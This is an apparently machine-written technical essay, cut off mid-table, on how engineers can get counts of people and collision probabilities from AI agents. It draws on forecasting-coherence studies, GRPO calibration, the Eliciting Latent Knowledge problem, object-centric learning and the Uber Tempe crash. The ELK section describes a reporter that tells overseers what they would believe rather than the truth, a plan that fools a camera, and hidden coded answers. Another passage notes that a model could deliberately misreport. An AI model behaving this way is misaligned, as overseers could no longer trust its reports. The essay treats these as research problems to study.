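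At least one of the two answers must be wrong by 0.025 or more, but we can't tell which from the check. If the true probability of contact is 0.03, the first answer is wrong, and if it is 0.08, the second is. Dividing both answers by 1.05 makes them coherent but not necessarily more accurate.

The engineers can also compare the agent's answers for different horizons, since contact within 40 steps can't be less likely than contact within 20. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a candidate can't be more likely to win an election by at least 5 per cent than by at least 1 per cent. To check answers that depend on a hidden cause, the engineers can ask separately for the chance that a nurse is behind the door and for the chances of contact with and without her there. In the earlier example, these implied a risk of about 0.03, which a direct answer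 of 0.08 would contradict.

### How coherent the answers are

*Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) points out that the rules of probability alone do not make a model's answers agree across separate conversations, because those conversations do not share a context. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked three models related questions about real future events. When they asked the questions in separate conversations, almost every model broke each rule in more than half of the scenarios. When they asked them in one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke a rule in three of the 30 scenarios and Gemma 4 in one.

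In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) found the same pattern with 14 related events about a stock's next daily return. Asking one model about all 14 together removed nearly all of the incoherence. Irrelevant remarks in the question increased the incoherence, sometimes tenfold. One of the most harmful was a note from someone who said they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of 70 per cent.

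Asking related questions together gives more usable numbers but a weaker test, because the model can subtract its first answer from 1 to get the second. The engineers should test each question in a separate conversation, even if they later ask them all at once.

Newer models do better. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven models written evidence and asked each question separately. The models almost always passed simple checks, such as whether the probabilities of an event and its negation sum to 1. Potash also compared each direct answer with the one implied by the model's answers about a hidden cause, as in the nurse example. The average gap was below 2 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, but larger for the other five models.

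Asking each question in three wordings separated unstable answers from lasting contradictions. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would help. Many of Gemini's gaps stayed in the same direction, and averaging would not remove them. In every model, larger gaps went with larger errors, which makes a gap a useful warning even when nobody knows the right answer. But Potash used only questions with true probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, so the results may not apply to a risk of one in a thousand.

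Engineers can use the number a model writes, or they can read the probabilities the network assigns to the first token of its answer. The choice also affects how consistent the estimates are. The probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to 1. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), one open model violated this rule by an average of 0.293 with the first-token method and 0.122 with written numbers.

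Coherent answers can still be wrong. A model that always gave contact a probability of 0 and no contact a probability of 1 would pass every check. The more coherent of the 15 models that Andrews and Sarkar tested tended to be more accurate, but all 15 Brier scores fell between 0.197 and 0.216. Exactly seven of the 14 events happen whatever the stock does, so the best constant forecast is 0.5, which would score 0.25. The models beat that, but so would anyone who knew roughly how often returns fall in each range.

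### Whether the answers match the decisions

Yamin and colleagues asked models for the probability that a patient had a disease and, in a separate conversation, whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability reflected all the model's information about the disease, then among patients with the same stated probability, the model's decisions would not help predict who was ill. The decisions did help predict this in all 16 combinations of model and task.

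The decisions usually contained a modest amount of information that the stated probabilities left out. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the disease by about 5 or 6 per cent on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, with wide uncertainty, and by 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout. The delivery robot would show the same fault if it stated a 2 per cent risk at every doorway but slowed down mainly at those with someone behind the door. Yamin and colleagues add that a sophisticated model could pass their tests while deliberately misreporting.

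In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: kidney disease, a game of hidden roles and the results of social science experiments. For the best models, a single stated probability predicted the other answers and decisions more than 90 per cent as well as all the remaining responses combined.

Weaker models were less consistent. Three instructions should produce the same decisions in an agent that maximizes its average result: act if the probability is above one third, treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or accept a bet that wins 2 or loses 1. Weaker models often accepted the bet only at a higher probability. The strongest models showed little of this effect.

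The reasoning that a model writes before it answers also changes the probability it states. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences in the reasoning. The engineers should therefore copy the conversation that led to the robot's action and ask their question in the copy. A fresh conversation might give a different probability, and a question in the original might change what the robot does next. Both studies used single decisions about written cases, so neither shows how well stated probabilities match the actions of a robot that keeps moving.

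### Training a model to state probabilities

Designers can also reward a model for stating good probabilities, but one common training method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), makes models badly overconfident. In GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each question. The method calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

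In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) tested GRPO on uncertain events. A model that stated a probability p̂ received a reward of ln p̂ if the event happened and ln(1 − p̂) if it did not. Like the Brier score, this is a proper scoring rule, so the reward itself encourages calibration.

One experiment used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate. In the other, the language model Qwen3-4B predicted whether suppressing a particular gene would strongly affect a cell, and the correct answers came from real experiments. The table compares GRPO with a version that leaves out the division and with two other methods that do not use it, RLOO and PPO.

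| Training method | ECE, artificial data | ECE, gene data | AUC, artificial data | AUC, gene data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

On the artificial data, GRPO pushed every forecast to 0.01 or 0.99, the lowest and highest values available. The true rates were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so those below 0.5 average about 0.25, and a forecast of 0.01 for them is too low by about 0.24 on average. This gap accounts for almost exactly the error in the table. All four methods were about equally good at predicting which outcome was more likely, so measuring only accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

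A group of two answers shows the cause. Suppose the true probability is 0.7 and the model answers 0.7 once and 0.9 once. If the event happens, the rewards are −0.357 and −0.105, so the answer 0.9 is 0.126 above the average. If it doesn't, the rewards are −1.204 and −2.303, and 0.9 is 0.549 below the average. Without the division, the expected advantage of 0.9 is 0.7 × 0.126 − 0.3 × 0.549, or about −0.08, so training correctly discourages it.

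In a group of two, the standard deviation equals each answer's distance from the average. Dividing by it turns the advantage of answering 0.9 into +1 if the event happens and −1 if it doesn't. The expected advantage is then 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, so training encourages the overconfident answer. The same calculation favours 0.99 over 0.9. In larger groups, once the forecasts cluster above one half, rewards vary more when the event doesn't happen, so the division shrinks the penalty for overconfidence more than it shrinks the reward.

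These results apply to models that GRPO trains to state probabilities. They do not show that training a robot with GRPO to deliver parcels would make its answers about risk worse. The gene experiment differs from a hospital in two ways. The model could answer only with whole percentages from 1 to 99, so it could not express a risk of one in a thousand. Bereket and Leskovec chose equal numbers of strong and weak effects, although strong ones are rare. A robot that learned from episodes, half of which ended in contact, could be calibrated on those episodes and still greatly overestimate the risk in an ordinary corridor.

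### Asking for a count

Models have been much less reliable at counting what they see. *CountVideoBench* (2026) showed 20 people and several models ten frames from each of 104 videos and asked them to count the objects. People gave the exact number 90.8 per cent of the time, and the best models, which included Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so 26.9 per cent of the time. Even the least accurate person scored 71.2 per cent. People had no time limit, but their scores show that the frames usually contained enough information.

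*Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (2025) found that models had particular trouble with images containing several types of object, and a hospital corridor contains people, beds and trolleys. Neither benchmark focuses on people, and newer models may count better, so the engineers need to test their own model on their own corridor. They should record the size of each error as well as how often the count is exact. Missing one person may be harmless when there are 12 in the corridor but harmful when there is only one.

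The probing experiments on images and videos showed that a model's activations can contain the right count even when its answer is wrong. Written reports cause a different problem because they may not say how many people were there. For example, "two nurses and a patient's family" doesn't give the size of the family, so a model that returns a single number has to guess it.

### Translating or predicting what a person would believe

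Training a model on more questions and answers may not fix this, because the answers come from people, who can also be mistaken. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem using an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the AI, called the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and the AI carries out the plan whose forecast looks best to people. A plan that lets a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera would look good to them. But the predictor could hardly forecast that picture without some information about the theft.

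The obvious remedy is to add a reporter, an extra output that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's internal computation. The designers train it on cases that people can judge with confidence and hope it will also answer correctly in harder ones. Two very different reporters would fit this training equally well: a "direct translator", which translates what the predictor has computed into an answer, and a "human simulator", which answers with what a person would believe after watching the video.

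Suppose people watch recordings of the hospital corridor and count everyone in them. If everyone is visible, both reporters return the right count. If a nurse is standing behind a door and the predictor has detected her from the distance sensors, the translator returns 1 and the simulator returns 0. If the people who supplied the training answers sometimes overlooked someone, the simulator would fit those answers better than the translator.

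The difference matters most when the agent plans with the reported count. A robot that has to keep the reported number of people at risk low could choose plans that keep people out of the camera's view. Language models raise a further concern because they first learn to predict human writing. Christiano and colleagues think such models may become harder to understand as they improve. If so, it would become less clear whether the models use words to explain what they have worked out or to predict what a person would say.

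### Proposed remedies

Christiano and colleagues test each remedy by looking for any conceivable case where it would fail. One remedy is to have a person stage a trick that other viewers would miss, such as hiding a colleague behind a trolley, and then supply the true answer. This rules out a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer, but not one that simulates an extremely careful viewer, who would still miss tricks that no person could understand. AI assistants could improve people's understanding, but training them to explain everything the predictor has learned might take far more resources than training the predictor did.

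Another remedy is to penalise complicated reporters, since a translator may only have to look up the answer, while a simulator has to reproduce a person's whole way of understanding a scene. The paper's counterexample involves counting the people in a room. If the predictor represents the room as atoms or fields, converting these into a number of people could be more complicated than imitating a viewer. Penalising slow reporters has a similar weakness, but Christiano and colleagues consider it more promising because well-chosen training questions might make translation faster than simulation.

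The Alignment Research Center, which published the paper, then held a contest for better ideas. According to *ELK prize results*, the center received 197 proposals and gave prizes to 32 that overcame all the counterexamples listed by then. The center also described new counterexamples to the main types of winning proposal.

One of these rewards the reporter if a second AI finds its answers useful, since true answers should contain useful information. But a reporter could hide coded information in its answers to questions that people can't check. Another penalises sudden changes in the answers when the predictor's activations change only slightly. Suppose a thief puts up a screen a little faster in each of several attempts. A simulator's answer would flip once the screen went up too fast for the camera to catch. This remedy fails if the predictor stores facts as sentences, because inserting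 "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning while changing the activations only slightly.

A counterexample of this sort proves that a remedy is not guaranteed to work, but the remedy may still work in a hospital. For a person count, the engineers can also get labels that include hidden people from a simulation of the corridor, as they can with probes, an advantage that Christiano and colleagues do not assume. They can then train the reporter on cases in which the human simulator gives the wrong answer. This works only for situations that somebody has thought to simulate.

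### Whether a reporter can come with a guarantee

Automated ontology identification would be a general method for finding a safe reporter, given a predictor and a set of easy cases that people can answer perfectly. The reporter must never answer "yes" when the truth is "no", though it may make the opposite mistake. It must also answer "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

There is an informal argument that no such method can exist. If the reporter's "yes" is always right, the designers can add the new case to the easy set and run the method again. If they can also always find a predictor that computes what the next step needs, they can repeat this until the method has answered every case correctly. But extending a concept such as "person" to strange new cases depends partly on people's values, and the easy answers contained no information about values. Nobody has proved that the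 repeated steps would reach every case.

A common reply is that the method only has to handle clear cases. A reporter could return "ambiguous" for the rest, and an agent could choose plans whose results are clear. Defenders of the argument answer that recognising an ambiguous case also requires values. They imagine surgery that turns a dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. Its organs would look healthy, but it would starve because it could not digest any food on Earth. Doing the same to a diamond would not matter to its owner. Recognising that "healthy" is ambiguous here while "still in the vault" is clear requires knowing what people want from dogs and from diamonds.

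Another reply is to question the assumption that a suitable predictor can always be found. This assumption becomes stronger as the method has to cover more disputed cases, so it may be the source of the implausible conclusion. For example, a process that stopped at the logical consequences of the easy answers would never have to determine what counts as a person.

Even if the argument succeeds, it rules out only a reporter that has a perfect guarantee and also answers questions beyond the easy cases. It does not rule out ordinary statistical learning, in which a person count is wrong at some measured rate.

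## Giving the agent an explicit list of people and objects

Engineers who design an agent can put an object list between its sensors and its policy, so they don't have to search its activations for people or query it about them. A detector marks the people and things in each observation, a tracker matches them with those from the previous step, and the policy chooses an action from the resulting list. A program can then count people by looping over the list, provided that the detector and tracker give each person exactly one entry, labeled as a person.

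### An object list for the delivery robot

Each entry in the robot's list might contain an identity number, a type, a position and a velocity. The whole program takes a few lines:

```
at every time step:
    objects = track(objects, detect(camera_image, distances))
    action  = policy(objects)

function person_count(objects, region):
    count = 0
    for each object in objects:
        if object.type is "person" and object.position is in region:
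            count = count + 1
    return count
```

The function does not depend on what information training preserved in the policy's latent state, so it still works after the engineers change the rewards or retrain the robot. A hand-written rule can use the same list, for example to make the robot crawl whenever a person is within three metres.

Engineers who need only a count could run a detector alongside an ordinary agent. If the policy also has to act on the detector's list, people can affect its decisions only through their entries. This makes the decisions easier to explain but the detector's mistakes more dangerous, because the robot cannot steer around someone who is missing from the list.

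The loop counts only people the robot has detected. If a nurse goes behind a door, the tracker can keep her on the list with her last known position, and the designers have to decide how long she stays on it.

The types stored in the list can also cause counting errors. Suppose the detector gives a patient in a wheelchair a single entry, with a probability of 0.55 for "wheelchair" and 0.45 for "person". If the list keeps only the likelier type, the loop doesn't count her. Storing both probabilities and summing those for "person" gives an expected count of 0.45, which is better than zero but still too low. A better detector would produce separate entries for the patient and the wheelchair.

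### Taxis, walls and the first object lists

The use of typed objects in reinforcement learning goes back to *An Object-Oriented Representation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, by Diuk, Cohen and Littman (2008). In their object-oriented MDPs, the designers define classes of object, the attributes of each class, and relations between objects, such as "touches on the north side". The state is the list of all the objects' attribute values, and the agent learns how its actions change these values when certain relations hold.

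In one test, a taxi on a 5 × 5 grid had to pick up a passenger and drive to a destination. The list contained one taxi, one passenger, one destination and 26 pieces of wall. The learning algorithm described each situation with seven true-or-false digits. For example, the taxi moved east from a cell with a wall on its west side (1001001) and then from a cell without one (1000001). Both moves increased its x coordinate by 1, so the algorithm replaced the digit that differed with a wildcard, giving 100\*001. It had learned that a wall to the west does not affect moving east, and it could apply this rule in every cell.

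The comparison algorithm received the taxi's coordinates and a diagram showing which variables influence which. It had to learn separately what driving does at different locations.

| Grid | Number of states | Steps to learn with objects | Steps to learn with coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 500 | 529 | 1,676 |
| 10 × 10 | 7,200 | 821 | 19,866 |

Diuk and colleagues also applied the method to the video game Pitfall. A simple program found the objects on the screen by their colours and sorted them into six types, including logs, holes and ladders. After 494 actions, the agent had learned the best way across the first screen.

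Part of this speed came from human knowledge, because the researchers chose the classes and relations. The algorithm also works only in deterministic worlds. It learns what will happen under given conditions, so it cannot represent an event that happens 3 per cent of the time.

### Three designs

Later systems differ mainly in who decides what an entry stands for. The table compares three designs.

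| Design | Source of the entries | What a program can count |
|---|---|---|
| List with hand-chosen types | A detector trained on labelled examples, or a simulator's memory | Entries of any type the designers included |
| Slots | A network that learns to divide images without labels | Slots in use, whatever they contain |
| Concept layer | A network layer whose outputs the designers have named | Anything the designers named, such as "people ahead" |

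### Absolute and relative positions

An object list does not necessarily make an agent better at its task. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 13 Atari games and found that agents with ordinary object lists scored lower than an agent that saw only pixels. The lists gave each object's absolute position on the screen, so an agent that had learned to collect a cauldron five pixels to its right in one part of the screen had to learn the same response again elsewhere.

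The remedy was to describe each object relative to an anchor, usually the player's own character. If the anchor has no particular orientation, the method replaces an object's position p with p − p₀, where p₀ is the anchor's position, and subtracts velocities in the same way. For example, if the delivery robot is the anchor and is 10 metres along the corridor, a nurse at 12 metres has a relative position of 2 metres ahead. Her relative position would be the same if both were 5 metres further on. If the anchor can turn, the method also rotates the positions to match the direction the anchor faces.

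The table compares a simple network, which joins all the entries into one long vector, with a transformer, which treats them as an unordered set. A score of 0 is random play and 1 is human level. The last two columns show how much of their score the trained agents lost when the researchers shifted the picture and when they altered the games in other ways.

| Input | Network | Score | Loss after shift | Loss in altered games |
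|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Image network | 0.69 | 88% | 7% |
| Absolute list | Simple | 0.62 | 44% | 62% |
| Relative list | Simple | 0.77 | 5% | 7% |
| Absolute list | Transformer | 0.54 | 50% | 30% |
| Relative list | Transformer | 1.10 | 1% | 4% |

The small losses after a shift are random variation, because shifting everything equally leaves relative positions unchanged. The altered games are a fairer test, and agents given relative lists lost about as little on them as agents given pixels. The transformer's large gain in score came mainly from a few games, such as Asterix.

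The choice of network also determines whether an agent can cope with a changing number of people. When the researchers shuffled the entries, the simple networks lost 85 to 93 per cent of their score, while the transformers lost almost nothing. In a game of tag, the transformer with relative positions trained with five distracting objects and then did equally well with none or ten. The simple network could accept at most nine objects.

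The anchor has to be relevant to the task. The tag agent made 22.4 catches per episode with itself as the anchor and 20.7 with its target, but only 1.4 with a fixed landmark and 0.7 with a distracting object. With absolute positions it made 1.8.

Relative positions work as well as absolute ones for counting people, because subtracting the robot's position doesn't change the number of entries in the list. With relative positions, however, the agent can locate a region fixed in the building, such as the 12 metres before the double doors, only if the list also includes the doors.

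The policy's actions may still not depend on how many entries the list has. This transformer averages its outputs over all objects before it chooses an action, so duplicating every entry would not change the agent's behaviour, whereas a loop that counts the entries would return twice the number.

All these results assume perfect detection. In the Atari games, Derstroff and colleagues read the objects' positions from the game's memory. They did not test what happens when an object is missing from the list or listed twice, the errors that matter most for a count.

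### How slots divide a scene

Training a detector requires labelled images. Slot methods try to work without labels by having a network divide each image into parts on its own. Most use a procedure called slot attention, which *MetaSlot* (2025) describes in detail.

A network first turns the image into a set of feature vectors, one for each small patch. A fixed number K of slots start as random vectors. The slots then compete for the patches, with slot j receiving this share of patch i:

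aᵢⱼ = exp(kᵢ · qⱼ / √D) / Σₗ exp(kᵢ · qₗ / √D)

Here kᵢ is a vector computed from the patch, qⱼ is one computed from the slot, and D is the number of entries in each. The shares of each patch add up to 1. If two slots have scores of 2 and 0 for a patch, the first gets 88 per cent of it and the second gets 12 per cent. Each slot then takes a weighted average of the patches and updates its vector, and the shares are recalculated. After several rounds, a decoder rebuilds the image, or features of it, from the slots, and training reduces the error in the rebuilt version.

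This often puts separate objects into separate slots, because an object's patches tend to resemble each other. But *Reconstruction-Guided Slot Curriculum* (2026) points out that the loss also allows several slots to share one object, as long as the reconstruction is good.

### Why the number of slots is not a person count

A network with seven slots produces seven vectors for every image, even an image of an empty corridor. If a scene has fewer objects than slots, the spare slots compete for patches and split objects into parts, according to *Slot Attention with Re-Initialization and Self-Distillation* (2025). One slot might hold a porter's head and another his legs. If a scene has more objects than slots, some slots have to hold several objects, so a group of visitors might share one.

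Simply adding slots does not help. *Learning Object-Centric Representations Based on Slots in Real World Scenarios* (2025) raised the number of slots from the usual 7 to 80 on a standard set of everyday photographs, and the results became much worse on every measure. Slots can also duplicate each other. *When Attention Collapses* (2026) describes how, when several signals overlap and add together, two or more slots may concentrate on the same signal, leaving another without a slot.

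Several methods adjust the number of slots. *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2026) discards any slot whose average attention is close to zero and counts the remaining slots as objects. This removes empty slots, but a porter split between two slots would still be counted twice. *Slot Attention with Re-Initialization and Self-Distillation* also removes redundant slots, then runs the competition again because the discarded slots have already distorted those that remain. *Reconstruction-Guided Slot Curriculum* starts training with few slots and adds more where the reconstruction is worst.

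Other methods start with a large supply of slots and choose how many to use for each image. Ouyang et al. (2026), in *QASA*, observe that such methods often favour prominent objects over fine details and have usually performed worse than methods with a fixed number of slots. They report that their method, which keeps slots according to a measure of quality, outperforms fixed-number methods on complex scenes. A preference for prominent objects would be a serious fault in the delivery robot, which also has to detect people far away.

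Even a perfect division into objects would not give a person count, because the slots have no labels. Five slots might contain two people, a bed, a trolley and a poster. The slots also start from random vectors, so the slot that holds the nurse in one image may hold the bed in the next. To identify the slots that contain people, the engineers would have to train a probe on labelled slots, so they would still need the labels that the method was meant to avoid.

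### Slots in world models

Slots may still help an agent act. In *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Nishimoto and Matsubara (2026) built an agent called STICA, whose world model predicts how each slot will change. A separate vector represents the fixed background. The policy and value networks estimate how relevant each slot is to the decision and weight it accordingly.

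STICA was tested on eight tasks in Safety Gym, a set of simulated 3D spaces where the agent sees through its own camera and must reach targets or press buttons among obstacles. Its average return was 12.38, compared with 10.20 for DreamerV3, a leading agent with an undivided latent state. DreamerV3 did better on the task with the fewest and least varied objects, scoring 19.13 to STICA's 13.63.

The researchers then tested STICA with parts removed on two of the tasks. On its own, a world model that predicted objects separately improved results only slightly over a similar agent without objects. Much more of the gain came from the relevance weights and from the policy and value networks that worked on slots.

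Safety Gym also records how often an agent does something unsafe, but Nishimoto and Matsubara used only the rewards, so their results do not show whether the slots reduced collisions. The relevance weights are also not event probabilities. A weight of 0.9 on an obstacle means the obstacle probably matters to the decision, not that the agent will probably hit it.

*Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search*, by Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov (2026), adds slots to a descendant of MuZero. The designers set the number of slots, K, to the largest number of objects that could appear, so they had to know this limit beforehand. To keep each object in the same slot over time, the agent initializes the slots for each image from those of the previous image.

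On two robot-arm tasks, this agent performed about as well as the version without slots. The agent's networks process every pair of slots, so the computation grows with the square of the number of slots. Seven slots have 42 ordered pairs, and 80 slots have 6,320. Vakhitov and colleagues think the difficulty of dividing realistic scenes into objects is a major barrier to using the method in the real world.

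### Concept layers that contain counts

A concept layer, or concept bottleneck, is a layer of named outputs that are the only input to the rest of the network. It gives designers more control over what each output means. If one output is "people ahead", another program can read it directly, and an engineer can change it to see how the decision changes.

*Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (2025) combines this idea with an object detector. The system classifies photographs and does not control an agent, but it shows how a concept layer can count. The detector proposes boxes around objects, and a second network lists the concepts in each box and in the whole image. The system combines these lists into one, and a linear layer uses it to choose the answer.

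Detectors often draw several boxes around the same object, so the system deletes a box if it overlaps too much with one that has a higher confidence score. Overlap is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose two boxes around a porter are each 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and one lies 20 pixels to the right of the other. They share 16,000 pixels and cover 24,000, so the overlap is 0.67. With a limit of 0.5, the system would correctly delete one. But two nurses walking side by side, one partly hidden by the other, could produce the same two boxes, and the system would then wrongly delete one nurse's box.

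One way of combining the lists is to count how many of them contain a given concept:

count(concept) = Σⱼ 1[concept is active in j]

The sum includes all the boxes and the whole image, so a photograph of two pelicans can have a pelican count of 3, one for each bird and one for the whole picture. The linear layer can learn to allow for this, but a program that took the sum as the number of pelicans would be wrong.

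The researchers tested the system on photographs sorted by logical rules, some of which involved numbers of objects, as in the class "pair of pets". The system chose the right class 68.8 per cent of the time, compared with 58.8 per cent for a concept layer that used only the whole image. The whole-image version improved only to 60.0 per cent when given as many active concepts as the new system, so most of the gain came from treating objects separately. The new system's accuracy fell to 62.4 per cent when it used a general-purpose detector instead of one trained on the same kinds of object.

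On this test, combining the lists by taking each concept's highest value worked better than explicit counting, which made the linear layer fit the training examples too closely. Accuracy also fell when the system used more than three boxes per image, probably because the extra boxes included mistakes and duplicates.

### Concepts in an agent that acts

A list of named objects can help an engineer detect when an agent succeeds for the wrong reason. In Pong, agents often learn to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. An engineer can test for this by deleting the opponent's entry from the list and checking whether the agent still returns the ball.

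*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a dissertation that uses concept layers in reinforcement learning, notes the common assumptions that all the concepts are in a single layer and that the agent can easily perceive them. The second assumption holds for "person in view" but not for "person behind the door". The dissertation also calls for more studies of whether these layers are useful to people in practice.

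*GRAIL*, by Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2026), shows that the name of a relation does not guarantee its meaning. GRAIL is an agent that plays Atari games using a typed object list and logical rules, such as "go right if the player is left of a ladder". "Left of" should mean different things in different games. In Kangaroo, the player must also be on the same platform as the ladder, while in Skiing the player must be to the left of a flag and still uphill of it.

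Earlier systems relied on experts to write these definitions. GRAIL has a small network for each relation, which takes the distance between two objects and returns a number between 0 and 1. A language model writes a rough general definition of the relation. The training loss is

L = L_reward + (1 − γt/T) · c · L_concept

where L_concept measures how far the learned relation departs from the language model's definition, c sets how much this matters, and t/T is the fraction of training completed. In this formula γ is not the discount factor. With γ = 1, the influence of the definition fades to zero by the end of training. The table gives average returns in simplified games without enemies.

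| Source of the spatial concepts | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| None (pixels only) | 1,045 | 453 |
| Experts | 3,683 | 983 |
| The language model Claude, unchanged | 910 | 559 |
| Learned from reward alone | 1,280 | 953 |
| GRAIL, starting from Claude's definitions | 3,625 | 981 |

GRAIL did about as well as agents that used the experts' definitions. In the full games, the results depended on the measure. In Kangaroo, the GRAIL agent that used Claude's definitions had the highest return, 8,155, but reached the main goal only 0.79 times per episode, compared with 3.48 times for the agent with expert definitions. In Seaquest, the agent with expert definitions had the highest return but never rescued all the divers, while a version of GRAIL did so about once per episode.

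The learned relations were sometimes wrong. "Left of ladder" could become active for a ladder on a different platform. "On ladder" favoured the top platform, probably because reaching it brought a large reward. A concept that training adjusts to increase reward can keep its name while its meaning changes. If the delivery robot's designers let the reward adjust "person", it might come to cover anything that lowers the reward when hit. They can prevent this by training the detector on labels and then leaving it fixed. GRAIL's object types did not have this problem because they came from the game's memory.

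A concept can also carry information that its name does not suggest. If the value of "people ahead" can be fractional and the designers train it together with the policy, the network might output 2.03 for two people and an open door, and 2.00 for two people and a closed door. Rounding the output to a whole number before the policy receives it would remove the information about the door.

The full version of GRAIL is also only partly readable. It combines the logical rules with an ordinary network that works from pixels, and in Kangaroo and Seaquest the network has more control when enemies or missiles are close. The rules therefore explain less of the agent's behaviour in dangerous situations, which are the ones an engineer would most want to understand.

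### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was running an automated driving system developed by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, with an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The system kept a list of objects with their types and predicted paths. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the car hit her, but never classified her as a pedestrian.

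| Seconds before impact | Type in the list | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
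| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system predicted an object's path from its past positions and a goal that depended on the object's type. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was normally to continue along the lane. An object of type "other" had no goal, so the system treated it as standing still. Whenever the type changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions, so it repeatedly discarded the evidence that the woman was steadily crossing the road.

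Even if the system had classified her as a pedestrian, it might not have predicted that she would cross the road. It assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing only when they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict a crossing from a person's speed, but only if it had continuously classified that person as a pedestrian.

At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 74 metres from the point of collision and travelling at 45 miles per hour (72 km/h). Within the system's own braking limits, it could have stopped in about 42 metres. The system detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid the collision within those limits. Its designers had also made it wait one second before braking in an emergency, because they were worried about false alarms. It then sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The car was still moving at 39 miles per hour just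 before it hit her.

Errors in the object list were only part of the cause. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also blamed Uber's poor management of safety, among other factors. Uber kept the car's original emergency braking switched off while its own system was driving.

Uber later removed the one-second delay and changed the system to keep an object's earlier positions when its type changes, and to treat crossing the road away from a crosswalk as a possible goal. In a simulation of the crash, the new software classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. This is encouraging, but Uber tested the software on the same crash that had prompted the changes. The new software also classified her correctly, so the simulation doesn't show whether the car would have stopped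 if it hadn't.

The list did make the failure easy to trace, because investigators could read the type and path the system had assigned at each moment. This would have been much harder with a network that turned images directly into steering commands.

A loop that counted entries of type "pedestrian" would have returned 0 for the whole 5.6 seconds, although the woman had an entry throughout. The delivery robot could make the same mistake with a patient pushing a drip stand. Its designers can reduce this risk by having the loop return two counts, one of entries classified as people and a higher one that also includes any entry whose type is unknown or has recently changed. In Tempe, the higher count would have been at least 1 from 5.2 seconds before impact. A robot that slowed down for the higher count would also slow down for some trolleys, so the designers would have to decide how many false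 alarms the hospital can accept.

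## Adding an estimator of event probabilities

A program can count people from an object list, but the list does not give the probability that the robot will touch one of them. Engineers can train an event predictor, an extra network output that learns this probability from recorded runs, or they can give a program an explicit world model and calculate the probability from that.

A simple encounter shows how both methods work. The robot starts far from a person. At the next step it comes near the person with probability 0.2; otherwise the person walks away and the run ends safely. From "near", the robot collides with probability 0.05 and otherwise gets past. The chance of a collision from "far" is therefore 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. These probabilities are for a robot that always drives on.

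### Turning a value into a probability

The event predictor's value equals the probability of a collision if the reward is 1 for a collision and 0 for everything else, there is no discount, and the run ends at the first collision. Every return is then either 1 or 0, so if a collision has probability p, the expected return is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

If runs continued after a collision, the robot could bump into the same person twice and get a return of 2, so the value would be the expected number of collisions. For example, if half of the runs with a collision had exactly one more, the value of "near" would be 0.05 × 1.5 = 0.075, although the probability of any collision would still be 0.05.

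Only the event predictor receives this reward. The policy keeps its own rewards for delivering parcels, so adding the predictor does not teach the robot to collide.

The predictor can learn these values by temporal-difference learning, which moves the estimate for each state towards the estimate for the state that followed it:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + V(s′) − V(s)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state and α is the step size. A state that ends the run has a value of 0. Suppose both estimates start at 0 and α is 0.1. In the first run the robot comes near the person and collides, and in the second it comes near and gets past.

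| Run | Step | r + V(s′) | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Far to near | 0 | Far: 0 |
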